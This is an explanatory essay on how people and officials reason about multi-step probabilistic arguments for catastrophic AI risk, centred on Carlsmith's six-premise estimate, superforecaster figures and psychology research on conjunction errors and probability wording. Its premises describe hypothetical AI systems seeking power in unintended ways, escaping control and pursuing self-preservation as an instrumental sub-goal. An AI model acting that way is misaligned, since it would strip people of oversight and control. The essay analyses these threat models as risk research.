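# How policymakers and voters respond to multi-step, probabilistic arguments about catastrophic AI risk

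## The argument, its arithmetic and its audiences

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass deaths or comparable damage. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out, while existential risk also covers a permanent loss of human control or potential. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. People who take the risk seriously instead argue that companies will build a certain kind of system, that some of these systems will escape control, and that people will fail to regain it. Each claim is uncertain, and the conclusion depends on all of them. This multi-step argument usually ends in a probability.

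Voters and policymakers now have to judge such arguments, and by 2026 explicit warnings of extinction had reached the US Congress. Several fields study how people respond. Psychologists study how people combine uncertain steps and interpret probabilities, political scientists run experiments with legislators and officials, and survey researchers test messages about AI on the public. Their findings are easier to understand alongside a complete argument, preferably one that gives a number for every step.

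### Six steps and their product

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, supplied an argument of this kind. A philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he broke the case into six premises with a deadline of 2070 and gave each a rough percentage. In plain words:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and their internal models of the world represent, fairly accurately, what gaining power over people would lead to. (65%)
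2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. (40%)
4. Some systems, once in use, do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
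6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. (95%)

Each figure is below 100% because of a specific doubt. At the second step, Carlsmith allowed that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the useful work. At the fourth, he expected earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. The sixth step is largely a value judgement, and he admitted that he had not thought about it very much.

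Every percentage after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's 40% at step five, for example, applies only to futures in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Read on its own, it could be mistaken for a 40% chance that AI will take power from humanity. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the first step comes true in 650, and the second in 520 of those. The third step leaves 208, the fourth 135, the fifth 54 and the sixth 51. Multiplying the six percentages gives the same answer, 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%.

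The probability of a conjunction, in which several events all occur, follows the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), extended one step at a time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this rule does not require the steps to be independent. Independence matters only when someone leaves out the condition and multiplies P(A) by P(B). Suppose that two steps each have a 50% chance but share a cause, so that the second happens in 90% of the futures that contain the first. The probability of both is then 45%, but a reader who multiplies 50% by 50% gets 25%. Psychologists have documented several errors of this kind, which can make the total too high or too low.

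Even when the arithmetic is correct, small disagreements about each step can change the result greatly. Subtracting ten percentage points from every step lowers the product from 5.1% to 1.6%, while adding ten points to every step, with the last capped at 100%, raises it to about 13%. Two people who differ by twenty points on each question, a modest gap for forecasts about 2070, can therefore end up nearly eight times apart. Changes to the steps with the lowest probabilities matter most. Lowering step three from 40% to 30% reduces the total by a quarter, while lowering step six from 95% to 85% reduces it by about a tenth. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the steps gave results between about 1% and about 40%, and he reported that his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regrouped the argument into three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again arrived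 at about 5%, but he conceded that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate from 5% to above 10%. By the arithmetic above, adding less than ten percentage points to each step is enough to produce a change of that size. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises, so it is not strictly an update of the 5% estimate. He was then joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and he planned for the time being to accept shares in the company, which would give him a financial interest in the industry he was assessing.

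Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, to estimate the same six probabilities in a project that Open Philanthropy funded. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares the two sets of estimates and shows the running product after each step.

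| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 (median) | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
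| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The two chains give similar probabilities through step four. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, and the product of their estimates through step four still implies a one-in-ten chance of a trillion-dollar failure. The final estimates, 5% and 0.2%, obscure this agreement. They differ by a factor of about 25, nearly all of which comes from disagreement over whether people could recover from such a failure and what would count as a catastrophe if they could not.

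When asked the overall question directly, the superforecasters answered 1%, five times the product of their medians. Part of that gap may be mathematical, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of each person's product. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level ability, if AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then, so the chance of both events is 2.4%. A journalist could therefore attribute 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% or 6% to the same panel without making up a figure. A policymaker who hears one of these numbers needs to know which outcome it describes, by what date and on what condition.

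### Other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of premises gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith described his result as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out routes that do not centre on power-seeking, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

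Alternative routes are different chains of events that lead to the same outcome, and any one of them is enough. Their probabilities add, minus any overlap. Suppose the first route is Carlsmith's, at 5%, and the second, in which a small group of people uses AI to seize permanent control, has an invented probability of 3%. If the two can't both happen, the total is 8%. If they are independent, there is a 0.15% chance that both happen, which should be counted only once, so the total is 5% + 3% − 0.15%, or 7.85%.

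Some authors avoid the overlap by defining the routes so that they cannot coincide. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) begins with the arrival of transformative AI, followed by an AI takeover. The outcome is then benign only if the AI is both well aligned with human interests and corrigible, meaning open to correction by people. The formula for doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second path to futures not already counted in the first, so the two terms can be added. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* instead divides the total into existential outcomes that involve a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that do not. The second group includes a gradual, permanent loss of human control with no single disaster along the way, and omitting the group amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

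Adding probabilities can mislead as easily as multiplying them. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that if someone lists enough routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each, the sum becomes very large even though every estimate looks reasonable. The essay also notes that people seldom write out such a sum. Instead, they say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine the total.

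This limits what a critic or an advocate can achieve by attacking or defending a single step. Showing that step three was false would reduce the probability in Carlsmith's chain to zero, but in the invented example it would lower the total from about 8% to 3%.

### Why a small probability can justify action

An event with a 5% chance of happening will probably not happen, but it may still be worth guarding against. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they expect never to claim on it, because they can afford the premium but not the loss of their home.

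Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. It can be calculated for Carlsmith's fourth step because that step specifies the damage in dollars. A 13.5% chance of at least $1 trillion of damage is an expected loss of at least $135 billion, and the superforecasters' figures give about $104 billion. For a government, the useful figure is how much a policy would change the expected loss. A measure that cut the chance of a trillion-dollar failure by one percentage point would be worth at least $10 billion in avoided losses, before any discount for the years until the damage occurs. This calculation leaves out extinction. If the outcome were the death of everyone alive, about eight billion people, one percentage point would correspond to 80 million expected deaths.

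Such calculations show that a low probability alone doesn't justify inaction, but not that any particular policy is worth having. A rule may fail to reduce the risk, and slowing AI down would delay its benefits, among other drawbacks. If the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion probability can outweigh every other consideration, and many people reasonably refuse to act solely on a number that nobody can measure. That objection is much weaker at 5%, or even 1%, where the argument is mostly about whether the estimate is credible and whether a remedy would work.

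### Four audiences and four responses

In a democracy, people with different jobs share such decisions. Voters choose between candidates who take positions on dozens of issues besides AI. Legislators write and pass laws, hold hearings and have to win the next election. Their staff read the briefings, meet the experts and often decide which documents a member sees. Executive officials draft rules, run agencies and prepare for emergencies within the powers and budgets that legislators give them. Even when a staff member fully understands Carlsmith's argument, the legislator who casts the vote may know only its final percentage.

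"Response" can also mean four things. A person can understand the argument, which means being able to say what the steps are and how they combine. They can believe its conclusion, or assign it some probability. They can rank the problem against inflation, health care or war, and they can act on it by voting, sponsoring a bill or spending money. People can stop at any of the first three. A reader can understand every premise and reject the third, and a senator can believe the conclusion and still judge that this year's committee time belongs elsewhere. A legislator can even act without ever forming a view about the risk, by backing a bill because constituents want it.

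*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated" and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered the first two items, at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a risk can deserve some concern but less than it currently gets. Reporting only one of the two results would hide this overlap. The survey also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will pursue similar sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Much of the worry behind Carlsmith's third and fourth steps depends on this prediction.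 Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, so the exact percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole.

Each response needs a different kind of study. Researchers measure understanding with questions that have right answers, such as asking people to combine two probabilities or say which of two outcomes is more likely. Familiarity ratings like Field's are a weaker substitute because people can misjudge what they know. Opinion surveys measure belief. Researchers test whether a message changes belief by randomly assigning people to read different texts and then comparing their estimates.

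Researchers measure an issue's salience, which is how much it counts when people vote or set an agenda, by making people weigh it against other issues. They ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, or to choose between hypothetical candidates whose positions vary at random. A survey that asks only about AI cannot measure salience, because respondents can agree that AI is dangerous without weighing it against anything else.

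Action is the hardest response to observe. The strongest evidence comes from field experiments, which are randomised tests on people doing their ordinary work rather than answering a survey. A researcher might send different briefings to randomly chosen legislative offices and record who replies, asks for a meeting or sponsors a bill. Votes, budgets and the histories of older risks cover larger decisions, but without random assignment, an election, a disaster or a lobbying campaign may explain those decisions as well as any argument does.

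## How people judge a chain of uncertain steps

Carlsmith multiplied his six percentages and got about 5%. A reader without a calculator has to combine them some other way, and psychologists have studied how people do this since at least the 1950s. Common shortcuts can make a chain seem far more or far less likely than it is, so advocates and critics of the AI argument can each accuse the other side of a documented error.

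### Averages and best guesses

Taking the average is one such shortcut. Carlsmith's six figures average 64%, more than twelve times their product. An average can also move in the wrong direction as an argument gets longer. Adding Carlsmith's sixth step, at 95%, raises the average from 58% to 64% but lowers the product from 5.4% to 5.1%. The superforecasters' six medians average 50%, so a reader who compared averages would miss most of their disagreement with Carlsmith.

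Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, found a similar bias when people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. They judged the probability of the whole series to be closer to the probability of its individual events than it really was, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

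When people estimate the chance of several events combined, their guesses tend to stay too close to the chance of each single event. If ten independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 35%, so a guess close to 90% will be too high. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%, so a guess close to 10% will be too low. Applied to AI, this bias would lead people to overestimate the chance of any single multi-step route to catastrophe and to underestimate the combined danger from many routes.

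People who reason in stages can make a different mistake, which is to pick the most likely answer at one stage and then treat it as certain at the next. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) took up this idea in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*. Schum (1973), introducing the journal issue in which that paper appeared, described problems where each event is a link in an often long chain from what someone can observe to the hypothesis they want to judge. Military intelligence involves many such problems, and Johnson and Halpin (1974) addressed them for the US Army in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*.

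Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that a blurred photograph shows tanks. An attack is 70% likely if the tanks are there and 10% likely if they aren't, so the chance of an attack is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 52%. An analyst who decides the photograph shows tanks and forgets the doubt about it will report 70%. The gap widens as steps are added. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, but a reader who accepts each one before moving on ends with only the last 70% in mind.

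Readers who treat the best guess at each step as certain can also miss a risk entirely. Carlsmith gave his third step a 40% chance of being true, so such a reader will assume it's false and conclude that this route poses no risk.

### Why detail makes a forecast more convincing

The chance that several events all happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. The 64% average breaks this rule, since it is higher than Carlsmith's 40% for step three. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people break the rule even when they have no numbers to average. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

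In one test, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each answer fitted Linda's description, which sounds like a feminist and unlike a bank teller, instead of how probable each answer was.

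Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, in which case they made no error. They asked another 119 people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The researchers also gave 103 hospital physicians short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms. When the list contained both an unlikely symptom and the same symptom paired with a typical one, the physicians ranked the pair higher than the unlikely symptom alone 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had not assumed a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

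People make the same error when the parts of a combination are causally linked, as the steps of an AI argument are supposed to be and Linda's job and politics were not. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second, unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29%. Age helps to explain a heart attack, which apparently made the combination easier to believe.

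Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few large guesses.) A group of 245 students made the same kind of error when estimating the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. Their estimate was 2.2% when the question named no cause and 3.1% when it specified that an earthquake in California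 caused the flood.

According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who read a scenario linking a cause to an outcome find it natural to ask how likely the outcome would be if the cause had already occurred. An invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, and that high conditional probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both events happen. Readers could make the same mistake with Carlsmith's 40% at step five, which assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

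No forecaster in the Istanbul experiment saw both questions, so none of them personally ranked the invasion and the break above the break alone. The scenario may also have reminded some of them of a real possibility, in which case the group that didn't see it underestimated the risk of a break by overlooking Poland. The two sets of answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which set was further from the truth. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stretch the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so an 85% error rate in the Linda problem doesn't mean that people get 85% of everyday judgements wrong.

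Averaging cannot explain all of these mistakes. In a problem about a student runner, 48% of 96 undergraduates ranked two achievements together as more likely than either one alone, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman still thought that averaging might explain some errors, especially when people receive the separate probabilities as numbers, as they do with Carlsmith's premises.

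These findings create a difficult choice for anyone writing about AI risk. A reader may reasonably ask how software could kill people, and an answer that names a particular virus, laboratory and date is more convincing than a general one. But it is also less probable, because every added detail must also be true. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about lawyers who guess at a motive to make a case more convincing.

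### Setting each step too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that AI could cause human extinction, has warned about the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by breaking an event into many steps, giving each a reasonable-looking probability and multiplying these to get an overall probability that is much too low. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation and answers it point by point.

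Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people often multiply the wrong probabilities, because they judge a late step by how the world looks today instead of assuming that every earlier step has come true. Even people who know this rule may find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than watching it happen would. They also forget that an event may reach a given stage in other ways. People prefer to give probabilities in the middle of the scale, so a sceptic can push almost any overall probability towards zero by listing more stages.

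This last problem can arise from splitting a single step. Suppose a step has a 50% chance, and someone divides it into two parts that are equally hard to achieve. Each part should get about 71%, because 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly 0.5. A reader who gives each part 50% because that sounds reasonable will get 25% for the whole step, or about 6% if it is divided into four parts. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that smaller mistakes are enough to distort the result when the list is long. If ten steps each deserve 90%, their product is 35%, but rating each at 80% lowers it to 11%.

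Yudkowsky's real case was a forecast by Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. According to Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver reasoned that parties want reliable and electable nominees, that Trump did badly on both counts, and that the party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop him if he lasted long enough. Silver assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of the contest's six stages, which gives 1.6%, and he rounded that to 2%.

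In *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, a guest post for Scientific American, Peter Bruce, the founder of a statistics school, criticises both the number of stages and the probabilities in Silver's estimate. The choice of six stages was arbitrary, and the same method gives 6% with four stages and 0.8% with seven. Citing the researchers Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taeer Bar-Yam, Bruce also argues that Silver wrongly treated the stages as independent. A candidate who had survived the earlier stages would be much harder for party leaders to stop at the last one than a 50% chance suggests. To use invented figures, if Trump's chance of survival had risen from 50% at the first stage through 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% to 90% at the last, the product would have been 13%.

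Silver's estimates later rose to about that level. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his figures of 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his review of his mistakes, in which he called 2% and 5% too low and said that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He suspected that most of the problem came from not using a statistical model. He also cautioned that a single nomination reveals little about the quality of a forecast, and he was right, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The way he reached the 2% estimate is better evidence against it than Trump's victory. Correcting it to 10% or 15% would have multiplied it by at least five but still left Trump unlikely to win the nomination.

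Multiplying the probabilities is still valid as long as every figure is a correct conditional probability. Kaufman defends the method on these grounds. He had a personal reason to do so, because Yudkowsky had called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In that post, Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work.

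Kaufman replies that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote. He had also tried to imagine the world in which those steps had succeeded. For example, he gave a low probability to the simulation being too expensive, because computing power would probably be very cheap if technology became good enough to scan a frozen brain and simulate it. He considered other routes to revival and found them too unlikely to matter. He also wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up, so he was not a motivated sceptic. He concedes that people find it hard to absorb hypothetical surprises, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failing.

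Kaufman also argues that two examples picked by a critic can't show whether breaking an event into steps usually helps or hurts. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will pass through each stage on the way to a purchase, and he says these estimates do much better than a single guess at the overall rate. This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives limited support for applying it to AI. A company can count how many customers complete each stage and correct its figures the following month, whereas no one has data on how often civilisations recover after reaching Carlsmith's fourth step.

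It is unclear whether a reader who imagines the first four steps should then raise or lower the probability of the fifth. A trillion-dollar failure would show that developers had been unable to control their systems, which makes a further loss of control more likely, but it would also frighten governments and companies into responding, which makes that loss less likely. The superforecasters' 5% could therefore reflect either confidence in that response or a failure to picture how badly things had already gone.

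The same uncertainty applies to the superforecasters' estimates: their direct answer was 1%, but the product of their medians for each step was 0.2%. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that the product is too low, while Bar-Hillel's experiments suggest that people overestimate the probability of a long chain when they judge it directly.

### Adding up the routes

People easily omit routes to an outcome because they may not think of them until someone lists them. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities for the same event when it is described differently. Naming the particular ways an event could happen, which they called unpacking, raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternatives lowers it. When there are only two possibilities, people's estimates for them add up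 to 100%, but when there are more, the estimates for the parts tend to add up to more than the estimate for the whole.

In Kaufman's example, someone estimates a 50% chance that their country goes to war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. These estimates are consistent only if any war would be against both countries. If a war with just one of them is possible, the chance of war must be higher than 50%, or one of the other figures must be lower.

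A voter could do the same with AI. Suppose she gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance. An advocate then asks her about four routes that are defined so they can't overlap (a loss of control, an engineered pandemic, a coup and an accidental war), and she gives each of them 3%. These add up to 12%. The list may have reminded her of dangers she had overlooked, as Bar-Hillel's findings would suggest, or it may have led her to overrate four vivid possibilities. The later answer isn't necessarily better, so she has to adjust the total, the parts or both until they agree.

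Sceptics can use unpacking as well. Yudkowsky accused Kaufman of doing so even after Kaufman had revised his cryonics model, which listed ways revival could fail. Anyone could rewrite Carlsmith's premises in the same style, as a list of ways catastrophe could be avoided. For example, powerful systems might prove too expensive, safe designs might turn out to be easy, or an early accident might lead to strict regulation. The rewritten argument would have the same probability as the original, but support theory predicts that readers would find catastrophe less likely because they had seen these possibilities spelled out.

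### Evidence from slippery-slope arguments

In most of these experiments, people judged events, but an argument about AI risk also includes a conclusion about what to do. Psychologists have studied slippery-slope arguments, which involve both. Someone making such an argument opposes a modest proposal because it would start a chain of events that ends badly. For example, a campaigner might claim that legal cannabis will eventually lead to legal cocaine. Many warnings about AI have a similar form, in which building ever more capable systems now will end with humanity losing control of them.

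Hahn and Oaksford (2007) argued in *The rationality of informal argumentation* that some slippery slope arguments are much stronger than others, depending on their content, though philosophers have often classed such arguments as fallacies. On this view, a listener should judge a slippery slope like any other risk in decision theory, by how probable the bad outcome is and how bad it would be. A very harmful outcome can make the argument strong even at a modest probability, but only if the first step makes that outcome more likely.

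Probability seems to matter to real audiences. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments on what makes a slope look probable, which found that similarity was important. The more alike the beginning and end of the slope are, the more likely people are to put them in the same category, and accepting the first case can then shift the category boundary towards the last. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) describes the result in terms of two features, the judged probability of the steps and the overlap between the first action and its final consequence. If the same holds for AI, people who see a chatbot and a system that could seize power as the same kind of thing should find the argument stronger than people who see them as unrelated technologies.

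People also infer a speaker's attitudes from a slippery slope argument, as Haigh, Wood and Stewart found in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change*. A legislator may therefore take a warning about extinction as evidence that the witness dislikes AI, whatever the merits of the individual steps. Politics may matter too. PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking* describes an analysis of more than 57,000 Reddit comments, in which ChatGPT identified the slippery slope arguments. These were more common in conservative communities than in liberal ones, and comments that used them tended to receive more upvotes. The analysis covers only how Reddit commenters reason, so it does not show that conservatives in general would be more receptive to the case for AI risk.

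The comparison with AI is limited because a typical slippery-slope argument jumps from the first event to the last and leaves the listener to fill in the middle, while Carlsmith spelled out every step and gave each one a probability. Research on slippery slopes is therefore better evidence of how people might react to a one-sentence warning than of how they would handle an argument with six premises. Anderson et al. also note that there is little of this research.

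An experiment that varied the number of steps could separate some of the errors described above, and Carlsmith has already written both a three-premise and a six-premise version of his argument. Someone who multiplies the probabilities would get about 5% from either version. Someone who averages them would get 40% from the short version (65%, 35% and 20%) and 64% from the long one, so adding steps would raise the estimate. If the text left out the numbers, a reader who assigned 50% to every premise and multiplied would get 12.5% from the short version and 1.6% from the long one, so adding steps would lower the estimate.

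### What frequencies and training can repair

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. The second percentage can't be higher than the first, but most students gave a higher one. The researchers then reworded the question for new groups.

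| Version of the question | Students | Gave the impossible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Number of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Number out of 100, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another. The same format works for Carlsmith's argument, where the first step holds in 650 of 1,000 possible futures and all the steps hold in 51. A reader who follows the shrinking count is unlikely to conclude that the overall probability is 64%. However, the format doesn't make the estimates more certain. Nobody has observed 1,000 futures, and the 650 is as uncertain as the 65% it replaces.

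Psychologists have disagreed about how far this remedy goes. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews a 1996 dispute in which Gerd Gigerenzer argued that frequencies make several supposed biases disappear, including the conjunction fallacy. The table supports a weaker claim, since one student in nine still made the error in the easiest version. Asking for a count also did not prevent the error in another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, in which nobody saw both questions. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked another group about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth position, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth position.

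Statistical training has a similar limit. Among 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the two statements about Linda, compared with 82% of undergraduates. But when Tversky and Kahneman placed the same two statements in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, despite having taken advanced courses in probability. Training made no difference when one group judged the combination and another judged its parts. Offering money didn't help either. In a dice game with a $25 prize, 65% of students who played for real chose a bet that could never do better than another available bet, about the same as the 62% who only imagined playing.

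Tversky and Kahneman thought that tests with separate groups were closer to everyday life, where people seldom see a scenario next to the simpler event that includes it. A congressional aide who reads one detailed account of an AI disaster is certainly in that position. Even an aide with a statistics degree has nothing to compare the account with that would reveal an inconsistency. Whoever writes the briefing could provide that comparison by estimating the probability of the disaster as described and the probability of a disaster of that size by any route. The second estimate can never be lower than the first.

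## How officials read probabilities in words and numbers

Someone briefing officials on their estimate of the chance of an AI disaster could write "very unlikely", "5%" or "between 1% and 10%", and could add how sure they are of the estimate. National security agencies have faced this choice for decades, because they also advise officials on events whose probability nobody can measure. US agencies have generally preferred words. In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages.

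*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes two common worries about expressing probabilities as numbers. One is that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement, which might push officials into rash decisions. The other is that analysts may think about uncertainty in words and make mistakes when they translate it into figures. Experiments have tested both worries. Expressing probabilities in words also causes problems, because people disagree about what the words mean.

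### What "unlikely" means

Organisations that express probabilities in words often publish a scale that ties each phrase to a range of percentages. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments, and the two intelligence services in the table. The paper also derived a fourth scale from Americans' own interpretations of the phrases.

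| Phrase | IPCC | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence | American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% ("highly unlikely") | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |

The ranges that the IPCC and British scales assign to "very likely" do not overlap. The American and British intelligence services, which work closely together, defined every phrase differently. The British scale also had no phrase for some probabilities, such as those between 10% and 15%.

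Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers will follow it. British and Australian volunteers read eight sentences from an IPCC report and could consult the IPCC's scale. Their best estimates of what the probability phrases meant fell inside the official ranges only 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia. A scale based on American readers' answers captured 50% and 45% of the estimates. Professionals had similar difficulties. Ho and colleagues built another scale from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. It matched the British analysts' interpretations 79% of the time, compared with 56% for their own service's scale and 53% for the American service's.

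The low end of the scale matters most for AI risk. The US scale reserves "remote" for chances of 1% to 5%, but when asked for the number that best fitted "remote chance", the Canadian analysts gave 23% on average and the British analysts 17%, with wide variation in each group. Carlsmith's 5% would count as "remote" on the US scale, but an official who saw only the word might think the risk was three to five times as high, and another might think it was practically zero.

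Ho and colleagues recommend giving the phrase and the numbers together. Readers can still misinterpret a number, for instance by taking 5% to mean "at least 5%", but their interpretations differ much less than when they see only the word "remote".

### Deciding with words and with numbers

Friedman and colleagues tested whether numbers make officials rash by surveying 208 students at the US National War College and 199 at Air University, which both run advanced courses for mid-career officials. Most of the students were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from agencies such as the State Department. Another 1,458 people took the same survey online.

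The War College students and the online group read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces fighting an insurgency. Half saw the probabilities as phrases and half as the equivalent percentages. Each story came in pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions. Participants then rated their support, from 1 to 7, for taking the action and for waiting for more information.

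The rescue story contains a short multi-step argument. In its neutral version, half of the participants read that there was a 65% chance that the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers at a particular compound, and an 80% chance that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. The chance of success was therefore 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%. The other half read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. If the raid failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages.

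Officials were more cautious when they read probabilities as numbers rather than words. Among the Air University students, who read only this version of the rescue story, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Their support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers, by 0.45 points across all the stories.

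The result is weaker for the War College students. Across all their stories, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The only clear drop, 0.92 points, came in the neutral rescue story, the one the Air University students read. The evidence that numbers reduce officials' support for risky action therefore comes from a single story, although two separate groups reacted to it similarly.

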